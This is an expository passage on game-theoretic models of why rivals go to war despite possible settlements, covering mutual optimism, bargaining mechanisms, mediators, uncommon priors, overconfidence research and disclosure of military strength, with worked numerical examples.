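This war can break out even though acceptable odds exist. A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and a strong B puts its own at 0.5, so the optimism gap is 0.15, less than the combined costs of 0.2. Both sides would have preferred any odds between 0.55 and 0.6 to fighting. A small optimism gap therefore makes agreement possible but does not guarantee it.

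After B refuses an offer, A knows that B is strong and wants to offer more. Fey and Ramsay conclude that such wars happen because the model does not allow a second offer, not because both sides are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar reply with a case in which B is one of three types, with a 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 chance of winning. If all three are equally likely and war costs each side 0.1, A first offers B only 0.15, the least the weakest type would accept. If B refuses, A should next offer 0.4, which the strongest type would still refuse. A has become less optimistic after the first refusal, but is still optimistic enough to risk war. They add that negotiations must end at some point, because if A could always reopen them and so prevent B from attacking, A would have no reason to concede anything.

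### War without mutual optimism

Slantchev and Tarar claim that in their model war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answer that this is true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar define the side making the offer as optimistic exactly when it is confident enough to make the risky offer. They add that the other side cannot be optimistic at all, because it knows the true chances of winning. Fey and Ramsay instead define mutual optimism as the two sides' expected values from war adding up to more than the prize, or equivalently, an optimism gap larger than the combined costs. They also show that the claim fails once the side making the offer has even a tiny amount of private information about its own strength.

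The paper drops the premise that either side can impose peace and studies crises in which either can start a war. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, develop the same results. If the settlement does not depend on behaviour, peace cannot be certain when even one type on one side prefers war to the settlement. Whenever wars occur in equilibrium, at least one occurs without mutual optimism. Their theorems do not cover strategies that randomise. The table's pairings of a strong and a weak side are wars of this kind, because the strong side attacks even though the weak side would much rather have the coin. The 2011 paper compares this to the light in an office that two students share, which may often be on when both are in, although either can switch it on alone.

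Mutual optimism does not always lead to war either. In one of their examples, a country is equally likely to have a new weapon such as poison gas, only a defence against it, or neither. Countries with the weapon win 90% of the time against those with neither, and countries with the defence win 70% of the time against those with the weapon. All other pairs are evenly matched. A country with the defence wins about 57% of the time on average, so it prefers war to an even settlement if war does little damage. But its advantage is only over countries with the weapon, and those attack whatever it does. Its own choice matters only against the other two types, where its chances are even, so it keeps the peace. Two countries with the defence therefore settle, although each estimates its chance of winning at 57%.

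War can occur even when nobody is optimistic. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.2 in the two-type example, it is worth 0.45 to a strong side, which now prefers the coin. If every side expects the others to accept the coin toss, they all accept. But if a strong side expects other strong sides to attack, its choice matters only against weak rivals. War against them is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it attacks too. Strong sides then fight every rival because each expects other strong sides to attack. Fey and Ramsay give a three-type example in which similar expectations lead to war in eight of nine pairings.

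The 2011 paper also lets one side propose the terms when both have private information. Using the strengths from the two-type example, it proves that if war costs each side less than 0.075, a strong side refuses every offer it receives, even from a weak rival. It reports that at higher costs, war is still not confined to the pairing in which both sides are optimistic, if there are limits on what a side may infer from an unexpected offer.

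Slantchev and Tarar call the mathematics of the 2007 theorem impeccable, and the theorem still applies to any conflict that both sides must agree to fight. It does not show that private information is harmless when one side can attack alone. The risk-return trade-off explains how private information can lead to war, but Fey and Ramsay's later results undercut the claim that such wars always involve mutual optimism.

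Much of the trouble with a settlement lottery comes from using the same odds for every pair of rivals. Suppose the draw gave equally strong sides an even chance and gave a strong side a 0.8 chance against a weak one. Before learning its rival's type, a strong side would expect 0.65 from the draw and a weak side 0.35, each 0.1 more than from war. But whoever sets these odds has to know which sides are strong, and a weak side would gain by claiming to be strong.

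## Why the odds cannot follow unproved claims of strength

Suppose each side in the two-type example sends a clerk a sealed note saying whether it is strong or weak, and the clerk sets the odds by the formula just described. Equal claims get even odds, and a side that claims strength against a rival that admits weakness gets 0.8. If both sides were honest, they would accept these odds. But a weak side that claims to be strong gets 0.8 against a weak rival and 0.5 against a strong one, an average of 0.65 instead of 0.35. The lie nearly doubles its chance of the prize and carries no penalty, because the lottery replaces the war that would have exposed it. Every side therefore claims to be strong, and the clerk always sets even odds. A strong side would then rather fight, because it values war at 0.55 and the lottery at only 0.5.

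### Equal chances for every type

No other formula that always avoids war solves the problem. A weak side wants the prize as much as a strong one, so a given chance in the draw is worth the same to both. They differ only in how they would fare in a war, and such a formula never leads to one. Each side therefore makes whichever claim gives it the best average chance across the rivals it might face. Weak and strong sides will both be honest only if the two claims give the same average chance.

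The same limit applies to longer negotiations. The economist Roger Myerson's revelation principle holds that a clerk could reach any equilibrium outcome of two sides' offers and threats by asking each side for its type in private, and both would answer honestly. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, use this principle to study every possible bargaining procedure at once. The argument covers only claims that a side can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check, so it does not apply to verified disclosures or to contests in which a weak side cannot fake strength.

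In the two-type example, a strong side will fight unless its expected chance of winning the lottery is at least 0.55. A weak type of the same side must get at least the same chance, because it could claim to be strong. A's chance, averaged over its types, is therefore at least 0.55, and so is B's, for a total of at least 1.10. But exactly one side wins each draw, so the two averages must add up to 1. Therefore, no lottery can prevent a fight in every case.

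If fighting reduces each side's payoff by *c*, a strong side needs at least a 0.65 − *c* chance of winning the lottery. When both sides are strong, the chances they need add up to at most 1 only if *c* is at least 0.15. Every type would then accept a fair coin toss, which ignores all claims of strength.

Yet each pairing has odds that both sides would accept if they knew each other's types. With war costs of 0.1, two equally strong sides would accept anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and a strong side and a weak one would accept odds of 0.7 to 0.9 in favour of the strong side. The only obstacle is that the clerk cannot work out from unproved claims which odds to set.

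Fey and Ramsay prove the general version for rivals whose strengths are independent. Their result depends on the optimism gap between the strongest type of each side, which is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.30 in the example. If the combined costs of war are smaller than this gap, every bargaining procedure that lets either side choose war carries some risk of it. If the costs are at least as large, some procedure has a peaceful equilibrium. Bester and Wärneryd (2006) reached a similar conclusion in *Conflict and the Social Contract* for agents, including litigants, who are unsure of each other's fighting potential. If fighting destroys little enough, any contract between them must leave some probability of conflict.

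Even when war is costly enough for some peaceful procedure to exist, other procedures can still end in war. In a model by Reed that Fey and Ramsay discuss, A makes a single offer to B, and only B knows each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose A's chance is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A peaceful procedure then exists if the two sides' combined costs of war are 0.3, but A will make an offer that B is certain to accept only if those costs reach 0.6.

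An outside power could also pay the difference. In the two-type example, it would have to pay each side 0.05 of the prize's value to accept a fair coin toss, which raises the value of accepting to 0.55. When the losses from war are small, the amount it must pay can be much larger, in some cases approaching the full value of the prize.

Withholding part of the prize does not help. Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, let a third party do this to make claims of strength less attractive to the weak. For an indivisible prize, this would mean a lottery that sometimes has no winner. They found that peace requires exactly the same war costs as when the whole prize is always awarded. A smaller chance of the prize hurts a weak side and a strong side equally, so it cannot discourage one from claiming strength without discouraging the other.

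### Private costs and private strength

The problem is much easier if both sides agree on the chances of victory and are unsure only of each other's costs of fighting. Both sides will then accept a lottery with the same odds as the war, whatever their costs, so neither has to state them. Fey and Ramsay show that if costs may be as low as zero, a procedure that always avoids war must give each side an expected share equal to its chance of victory, whatever its costs. A government with low costs therefore gets no better terms than one with high costs, unless it runs some risk of war.

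Two historical cases illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

A side's cost of fighting affects only its own payoff from war, but its strength also affects its rival's payoff. When costs are private, one lottery can satisfy the most determined type of both sides, because those types' payoffs from war add up to less than the prize. When strength is private, a strong side doesn't know whether its rival is also strong, so its expected payoff from war includes the chance of facing a weak one. The expected payoffs of two strong sides then add up to more than the prize, and no single lottery can satisfy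 both.

### Correlated types

If types are independent, a weak side and a strong side expect the same mix of rivals, and the equal-chance result follows easily. Van Damme and Lang proved that the odds cannot reward unproved claims of strength even when types are correlated, though they found the opposite intuition appealing. If strong sides usually face weak rivals, perhaps because both recruit from the same pool of mercenaries, a weak side has good reason to believe its rival's claim of strength. A formula might therefore seem able to reward claims that the other side's type makes likely.

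In their model, two players with a common prior know what every agreement is worth to each of them, and the only private information is what disagreement would be worth. Their theorem assumes the following:

- Both players know for certain that some lottery would leave each of them better off than disagreement, whatever their types.
- The prior has full support, which means that every combination of types is possible, however unlikely.
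- The Pareto frontier is linear. This frontier is the set of agreements that nobody can improve on for one player without hurting the other, and it is linear if one player's gain always costs the other in the same proportion.

An indivisible prize always meets the last condition, because the lottery is worth *q* to A and 1 − *q* to B. Under these assumptions, any procedure that never ends in disagreement must give all types of a given player the same expected utility.

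The proof treats the procedure as a game in which each player's move is the type it reports. Because the players always agree, their payoffs always add up to 1. In such a game each player has a value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, and the two values also add up to 1. No type can expect less than its player's value from honest reporting, because it could switch to the strategy that guarantees that value. No type can expect more either. If one did, its player would average more than its value and the other player would average less than its own, which the other could prevent. Every type therefore expects exactly its player's value.

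A symmetric formula in the two-type example gives equal claims an even draw, and gives a side that claims strength odds of *b* against a rival that claims weakness. Claiming strength rather than weakness changes a side's odds from 0.5 to *b* if the rival says it is weak, and from 1 − *b* to 0.5 if the rival says it is strong. The change is *b* − 0.5 either way, so it makes no difference how likely each kind of rival is. Everyone therefore claims strength if *b* is above 0.5 and weakness if it is below.

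The theorem depends on full support, meaning that every pair of types is possible, because an impossible pair of claims would expose a lie. Suppose exactly one side is always strong. The clerk could give a 0.8 chance to whichever side claims strength and call off the draw if the claims match. A weak side that lied would then cause a war worth 0.1 to it, when telling the truth would have given it a 0.2 chance. But each side in this example can infer the other's type from its own, so neither has private information. The theorem also fails for three or more players with correlated types.

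The proof does not use the players' payoffs from disagreement, so it holds for private strength as well as private costs. But the assurance that peace is possible does not carry over. In van Damme and Lang's model, full support ensures that one fixed lottery is better than disagreement for every pair of types, and the players can adopt it without revealing anything. When strength is private and the costs of war are low, every type must still get the same expected chance, but no fixed lottery is good enough for both sides when both are strong.

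Fey and Ramsay reach a more pessimistic result for a different kind of correlation, in which a side that could do well in war knows that its rival would do badly. They let the two sides' payoffs from war take any values that add up to less than the prize, all equally likely. If either side can still attack after hearing the terms, no procedure guarantees peace, because honest reporting would require settlements that average four thirds of the prize.

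Peace becomes possible if the sides must commit before they hear the terms and a third party can punish impossible claims. Each side reports what war is worth to it, as a share of the prize, and receives that amount. If the reports add up to 1 or more, each side also pays a fine equal to the whole prize. Suppose a side's true figure is 0.4 and it knows that its rival's is somewhere between 0 and 0.6. If it claims 0.5, it gets 0.5 five times in six and −0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.33, which is less than the 0.4 it would get by being honest. The scheme needs an outside power strong enough to collect the fine.

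van Damme and Lang draw a lesson for negotiators as well. *Getting to Yes*, a popular manual by Fisher and Ury, teaches that the better your alternative to an agreement, the greater your power. If the other side cannot observe the alternative and both sides are sure to agree, improving it may not change the terms at all.

### Honest claims at the risk of war

War hurts a weak side more than a strong one, but a smaller chance of the prize does not. In the two-type example, war is worth 0.3 less to a weak side than to a strong one, whichever type of rival they face. Suppose that claiming strength leads to war with probability *r*. A weak side then gets 0.3*r* less from the claim than a strong side does. To keep weak sides honest, the procedure must give them at least what they could get by lying, so a strong side can expect at most 0.3*r* more than a weak one. If *r* is zero, a strong side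 can expect no more than a weak one, which is the equal-chance result.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, work out how an arbitrator with the power to enforce terms can make war as rare as possible. Their model has the same structure as the two-type example. Under their formulas, with war costs of 0.1, two sides that admit weakness get an even draw, a strong side gets odds of 0.7 against a weak one, and two sides that claim strength get no draw and fight.

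Under this rule, an honest weak side gets 0.5 against a weak rival and 0.3 against a strong one, an average of 0.4. If it lied, it would get 0.7 against a weak rival and a war worth 0.1 against a strong one, which also averages 0.4, so it has no reason to lie. A strong side averages 0.55, the same as it expects from war. The arbitrator deters lying with war between two sides that both claim to be strong, because an honest weak side never faces that war.

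| Procedure, with war costs of 0.1 | Share of pairings that fight |
|---|---|
| Fair coin that either side can refuse | 3/4 |
| Best fixed odds that either side can refuse | 1/2 |
| Odds that follow claims, with war if both claim strength | 1/4 |
| Suitable odds for types that both sides know | 0 |

The best fixed odds heavily favour one side. If A's chance of winning the lottery is 0.7 to 0.75, both types of A and a weak B accept, and only a strong B fights.

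The arbitrator's rule is hard to carry out because two strong sides refused a draw would both rather toss a coin than fight. If they can still have the toss afterwards, weak sides will act strong too, as with refusals of the fair coin. Van Damme and Lang accept that even a small chance of disagreement allows the terms to vary with type, but they have a low opinion of such procedures because rational players would expect to renegotiate. Assuming that both sides obey the result of a draw does not remove this difficulty, since here they would have to keep a promise not to hold one.

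If only one side's strength is private, the outcomes are simpler. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, consider procedures in which nothing is random except the private type and the players' choices. They show that every type that settles gets the same terms, because a type with worse terms could imitate one with better terms. Types too strong to accept those terms fight. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer could have produced the same result, however many proposals the two sides exchanged. This may explain why they found no significant relationship between ultimatums and war in data on past crises.

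### What a mediator can add

Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator who controls what each side learns about the other can make war exactly as rare as an arbitrator can. This holds even though the mediator knows nothing about the rivals, cannot check their claims, and cannot stop either side from rejecting the recommended odds and fighting.

In the two-type example with costs of 0.1, the mediator does no better than an open exchange of claims, since both lead to war in a quarter of pairings. The two differ if war costs each side 0.12. An arbitrator would then give a strong side odds of 0.64 against a weak one and let two strong sides toss a fair coin a third of the time. A mediator could not recommend 0.64 openly, because a strong side that knew its rival was weak would expect 0.68 from war.

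When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator recommends a 0.68 chance for the strong side in seven of nine cases and even odds in the other two, an average of 0.64. The mediator also recommends even odds to two strong sides when they avoid war, so a strong side that hears this recommendation puts the chance that its rival is strong at 0.6. War is worth 0.38 to it against a strong rival and 0.68 against a weak one, an average of 0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.5. This equals its chance in the lottery, so it gains nothing by fighting, although it would have attacked if it had known that its rival was weak.

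With the mediator, 1 in 6 pairings end in a fight. If the sides instead announce their types to each other, the lowest rate Hörner and colleagues find is 3 in 14. A strong side that learns its rival is weak always insists on 0.68, so weak sides are more tempted to lie. To deter lying, two sides that both claim to be strong must then fight more often.

The mediator therefore has to hear each side in private and keep what it says confidential, as Henry Kissinger did when he shuttled between Middle Eastern capitals in the 1970s. The mediator must also be willing to quit and let the two sides fight when both are strong. In this model, mediators who always sought a settlement would do no better than direct talks. The comparison covers simple exchanges of messages, and Hörner and colleagues leave open whether much longer conversations could match a mediator. They also note that confidential meetings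 have shown no advantage over direct talks in models where only the costs of war are private.

### Side payments

Side payments do not solve the problem if both sides value the prize equally. They move value from one side to the other, but two strong sides still need 0.55 each out of a total of 1. Van Damme and Lang extend their theorem to this case.

If one side values the prize more, both can gain if that side takes it and pays the other. Suppose the prize is worth $150 billion to A and $100 billion to B, both know this, and war costs each side a tenth of what the prize is worth to it. War is then worth $82.5 billion to a strong A and $55 billion to a strong B. If A takes the prize and pays B $60 billion, A keeps $90 billion and both do better than by fighting, whether they are strong or weak. Because the payment is fixed, neither side gains by exaggerating its strength, but A must be able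 to afford it.

Bargaining is more delicate when neither side knows how much the other values the prize. In *Peace Through Side Payments*, Lu, Lu and Riis (2026) study a contest in which the higher spender wins and neither player gets its spending back. One player can make a single proposal beforehand. If it offers to pay the other to stay out, many sums can support a peaceful equilibrium. None is secure, because the strongest type of proposer could gain by offering less and, if the other player refuses, exploiting that player's mistaken beliefs in the fight. If the proposer instead asks for money to stay out, peace can be secure under some conditions, but only if every type of proposer asks for the lowest value that the other player might put on the prize.

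## Rivals who start from different priors

In the two-type example, the rivals disagree only because each has a secret, so full disclosure would end the disagreement. But rivals who have no secrets and have read all the same reports can still disagree if they started from different priors.

Rivals who start from different priors learn much less from each other's behaviour. Suppose A already knows B's estimate and has seen all the evidence behind it. If A expects B to refuse a coin toss, B's refusal gives A no reason to change its own estimate.

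### The same record and an untried weapon

Suppose A and B have fought twenty battles with similar weapons and won ten each, and both know the full record. A then buys heavy long-range guns that no army has ever used. A single battle would decide the next war. On one theory, firepower decides battles, so the guns give A an 80% chance of winning. On the other, mobility decides them, and the guns will slow A's army so much that its chance is only 40%. A thinks the firepower theory is 90% likely, and B thinks it is 10% likely.

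A estimates its chance of winning at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. B puts A's chance at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and so its own at 0.56. The optimism gap is 0.76 − 0.44 = 0.32. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, A will accept a lottery only if it gives A at least a 0.66 chance of winning, and B only if it gives A at most 0.54, so no lottery is acceptable to both.

More battles between similarly armed sides would not bring A and B closer to agreement. Bayes' rule multiplies each rival's odds on a theory by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under that theory than under the other. Both theories imply that similarly armed sides each win about half their battles, so the ratio is 1. A's odds on the firepower theory stay at 9 to 1 and B's at 1 to 9, even after a thousand such battles.

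Battles with the new guns would help. If A won eight out of ten, the likelihood ratio would be (0.8/0.4)⁸ × (0.2/0.6)², or about 28. A would become almost certain of the firepower theory, and B's confidence in it would rise from 10% to 76%. The gap would fall to about 0.09, and both sides would accept odds between about 0.70 and 0.80. (Before any such test, A and B could also bet on its result, since each would expect to win the bet.)

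### Several models that fit the same data

Statisticians call a model unidentifiable if another model predicts exactly the same observations, so no amount of data from that setting can distinguish the two. A model is weakly identifiable if the data could distinguish it from another in principle, but a realistic amount barely does. In either case, the two models may make very different predictions in a new situation, and a side's choice between them depends mostly on its prior.

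Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* shows how this can make bargaining fail. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of some money to a responder, who can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose a responder has always rejected offers below 20%. It may dislike unfair treatment, or it may want a reputation that will bring better offers later. In one of Clifton's two models, fairness accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points and reputation for 5. In the other, fairness accounts for 5 and reputation for 15. Both models fit every past game equally well.

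The proposer now meets this responder in a game both know is the last, so reputation no longer matters. The responder will accept anything above 15% under the first model and anything above 5% under the second. A proposer who is 90% sure of the second model does best by offering just over 5%. That offer is worth about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, slightly more than the 0.85 the proposer would keep by offering just over 15%, which the responder would accept under either model. If the first model is true, the responder refuses the lower offer and both get nothing. A proposer who started with even odds on the two models would have offered just over 15%. Watching more games beforehand would not have changed either decision.

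The same problem can affect estimates of how bad a war would be for a rival. A government that has stood firm in every past crisis may not mind fighting much, or it may have been protecting its reputation. In a final dispute over a throne, only a government that doesn't mind fighting much would still insist on good odds. Clifton adds that a rival may deliberately make its motives hard to identify, and suggests specifying an AI agent's priors carefully because data may never correct them.

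### When optimism delays agreement

Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model of war they first published in 2004, in which two nations bargain while holding different priors about which would win a fight to a decisive end. This disagreement is one of the basic causes of war in the model, and fighting can reduce it by giving both sides the same new evidence.

Suppose a last battle will decide who gets the prize, and skirmishes before it are good evidence of each side's chances. Each side starts out as confident as if it had won seven of ten earlier skirmishes, so A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.3, a gap of 0.4. If A then wins *k* of *n* real skirmishes, A puts its chance at (7 + *k*)/(10 + *n*), and B puts A's chance at (3 + *k*)/(10 + *n*). The gap is now 4/(10 + *n*), whoever wins the skirmishes. After ten skirmishes it is 0.2, which is just small enough for them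 to agree on odds if each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting the last battle. But by then they have already suffered the losses of ten skirmishes, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

Optimism can also delay a bargain when neither side can fight. Ali (2006) describes two players who can divide a sum now or in one later round, when whichever player makes the offer can take everything. Each is certain that it will make that offer. If waiting shrinks the sum by a tenth, each expects to get 90% of the original sum by waiting. No immediate division gives both players that much, so they wait.

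Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, proved that the delay disappears if the players will remain optimistic for long enough. In the last round, the player making the offer would take everything. Each player is certain that it would make every later offer, so one round before the end each demands 0.9, and two rounds before the end 0.81. Seven rounds before the end each demands only about 0.48, so they can agree, and the player making the offer keeps 0.52. In the round before that, either can hope to get at most 0.9 × 0.52, or 0.47, by waiting, so they can agree then too. The same holds in every earlier round, so they agree at once if at least seven rounds are still to come. Making an offer is worth less when the other player is also optimistic and will reject a small share.

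Yildiz's theorem is of little help to rivals who disagree about a war, because it concerns bargaining without outside options, in which a player can gain only from terms that the other accepts. War is an outside option. An attacker does not need its rival's consent, so the rival's optimism does not lower what the attacker expects from fighting. With the new guns, A wants at least 0.66 and B will concede at most 0.54, however many rounds of talks remain.

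Optimists may also wait because they expect new evidence to prove them right. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, showed that players agree immediately if they learn slowly enough. But at any speed of learning, players who are patient enough can delay agreement for any length of time. In the example of the guns, suppose both sides will see one test battle before the war. A expects the test, on average, to raise B's estimate of A's chances from 0.44 to about 0.46. B expects it, on average, to lower A's estimate from 0.76 to about 0.73. Each has some reason to put off the talks until the other has seen the result. Yildiz (2012), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, notes that such delays can be costly even when both sides know from the start that they will happen.

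### Whether rational rivals can have different priors

In Smith and Stam's example, two countries watch a new weapon in a third country's war and draw different conclusions. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, reply that private information can explain this even if the countries share the same priors. They imagine six situations that rivals A and B initially consider equally likely, and A would win a war only in the first two. The true situation is the second. A cannot distinguish it from the fifth or sixth, and B cannot distinguish it from the third or fifth, so each puts A's chance at 1/3. Both then learn that the third situation is false. A had already ruled it out and stays at 1/3, but B's estimate of A's chance rises to 1/2.

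The example shows that rivals who share a prior can react differently to news. But if they pooled everything they knew, only the second and fifth situations would remain, and they would both put A's chance at 1/2. The disagreement about the guns, by contrast, would remain even after full disclosure.

Fey and Ramsay also think that different priors explain too little. They compare saying that nations fight because their priors differ to saying that nations fight because they like fighting. They cite Aumann's argument that rational people whose beliefs differ because of their education, culture or experience have different information, so a model should give them a common prior. The economist Stephen Morris, whom they also cite, accepts that common priors help to isolate the effects of information but denies that every question is about information. Smith and Stam answer that different priors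 are a useful way to study disagreement between rational actors.

In practice, how to set the odds depends on whether the rivals can resolve their disagreement by talking. A general's thirty years of training may count as information in Aumann's sense, but he can't pass it on to a rival in writing. Two such generals may therefore argue about the new guns as if they had different priors.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives a different argument for common priors, based on where priors come from. He supposes that an agent can ask what it would have believed before knowing which prior it would receive, and calls the answer its pre-prior. The agent is pre-rational if updating its pre-prior on everyone's priors yields its actual prior. That is, *q*(E | *p*) = *p*ᵢ(E) for every event E, where *q* is agent *i*'s pre-prior, *p* is the list of everyone's priors and *p*ᵢ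 is agent *i*'s own prior.

Suppose a coin toss sent A's general to an academy that favours firepower and B's to one that favours mobility, and they left with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 on the firepower theory. If A's general is pre-rational, the theory must be 90% likely given that the coin fell as it did. Had it fallen the other way, he would have had the other prior, so the theory must be 10% likely given that outcome. But the coin had no connection with whether the theory is true, so the two probabilities should be equal. Both generals can be pre-rational and accept this account of their training only if their priors are the same. If the academies taught them different facts, the generals differ in information, which they could exchange.

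Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To be pre-rational, each must believe that their own prior tracks the truth, and that the other astronomer's prior tracks it only to the extent that it correlates with their own. Ordinary genetic inheritance does not support this belief, because siblings get their genes by the same random process. Hanson does not assume that everyone has the same pre-prior, so two pre-rational rivals could still disagree if each believed that their own origins were more reliable.

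Pre-rationality is a demanding standard. In the comments on Wei Dai's post *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, a critic suspects that they would have held much less rational beliefs if born in the Dark Ages, and thinks those beliefs would have been mistakes rather than sensible updates of a pre-prior on different data. Hanson accepts that someone who reasons this way is not pre-rational by his definition. Another post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, says the argument is not clearly right, but is a strong reason for common priors if it is. The critic has a point, because people can reasonably trust their present beliefs while admitting that a worse upbringing would have given them worse ones. That defence is less convincing for the two generals, since neither has much reason to think that the coin sent them to the better academy.

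Confidence may also come from sources that have little to do with truth. Evolutionary biologists have proposed that overconfidence can be an advantage because it strengthens resolve and helps bluff opponents, even if it sometimes leads to disaster. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, found such advantages in an agent-based model of war, a computer simulation of many interacting decision-makers. A government that suspects its confidence has this origin should not treat it as evidence of its army's strength.

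### How well people predict the winner

Even experts have had trouble estimating who will win. Political scientists usually measure relative military power with the capability ratio, which compares two states on figures such as population, industrial output and troop numbers. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a new score from the same data that was an order of magnitude better at predicting those outcomes. Replacing the ratio with this score in 18 other analyses usually improved the fit.

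The data held much more information than the standard formula extracted. Two general staffs could agree on every figure and still reach very different win estimates because they combined the figures differently. The experts' rankings may not bring those estimates closer either. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that quantitative rankings and dashboards of national power can give false confidence.

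People also tend to read evidence in their own favour. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. They randomly assigned half to be plaintiffs suing for $100,000 and half to be defendants. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair failed to settle, the plaintiff would get the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before negotiating, the students guessed the award, and an accurate guess earned them money or points towards their grade.

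Plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the last five minutes, failing to settle cost a pair another $10,000, less than half the average gap. The experimenters asked the students in another group to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In that group the gap was $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed their own weaknesses |
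|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Neither side had private information about the case, and their roles were random, so being the plaintiff was no evidence about the judge's award. On Hanson's account, the role should not have affected anyone's guess. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively, which fits the finding that it helped to ask them to look for weaknesses in their own case. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

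The students were new to litigation, but Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers may have the same bias. National security officials also make overconfident judgements. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

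Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the estimates, for which lower is better. The average official scored 0.280, worse than the 0.250 earned by answering 50% to every question. Some officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274, clearly better than the 0.291 of those who did not, but still worse than answering 50% every time. A warning may have helped these officials more than it helped the litigants because the officials had no side to defend, and a general who must predict the result of a war is more like a litigant.

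In another of Friedman's tests, some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average estimates for a claim and its opposite added up to 110%. If general staffs overestimate their own side's chance of winning in the same way, that alone would create an optimism gap of 0.10. A gap of that size would halve the range of acceptable odds if war cost each side 0.1, and leave no acceptable odds if it cost each side 0.02. Friedman recommends assessing several possible outcomes together. A staff that had to estimate the chances of both victory and defeat might notice that they added up to more than 100%.

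Most of these questions were about present facts rather than the results of wars, and officials take less care over surveys than over real decisions. The officials were even more overconfident in the forecasts Friedman collected. But Friedman also cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident, so overconfidence is not inevitable in official work.

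Friedman advises officials who feel 90% sure of something to treat the chance as closer to 60%. Two rivals who each put their chance of victory at 0.9 have an optimism gap of 0.8, far more than the combined cost of most wars in these examples. If both followed the advice, the gap would fall to 0.2, and with war costs of 0.1 each, both would be barely willing to accept a fair coin toss.

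## What revealing strength costs

A strong side can't get better odds just by claiming to be strong, because a weak side could make the same claim. But it may be able to prove its strength, perhaps by letting the rival's officers count its guns. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have found many credible ways to do this without losing much.

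In the two-type example, free and reliable proof of strength would prevent every war. Strong sides would open their camps to inspection, so rivals would take a closed camp as a sign of weakness. The lottery's odds could then match the two sides' actual strengths, and every side would prefer the lottery to war.

Economists call the general argument unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. In a dispute over a prize, suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. B considers all four equally likely, and the lottery's odds are based on B's estimate. If A never disclosed anything, B would estimate 0.5, so an A with a chance of 0.8 does better by proving it. Once B expects that, B takes silence to mean one of the other three chances, which average 0.4, so an A with a chance of 0.6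 gains by proving it too. The remaining two average 0.3, so an A with a chance of 0.4 also discloses. Only an A with a chance of 0.2 stays silent, and B can infer that chance from the silence.

Nobody has to order these disclosures, because each type makes them for its own benefit. But B can learn something from A's silence only if B knows that a strong A could prove its strength. The proof must also leave A as strong as before, and revealing military secrets often weakens A.

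### A secret weapon

Suppose A has a weapon that B doesn't know about, so B thinks the two sides are evenly matched. A wins the war with probability 0.8 if it uses the weapon by surprise, but only 0.6 if B learns of the weapon in time to prepare. War costs each side 0.1.

| | Weapon kept secret | Weapon disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B's estimate of A's chance | 0.5 | 0.6 |
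| Value of war to A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Lowest odds A will accept | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Highest odds B will concede | 0.6 | 0.7 |

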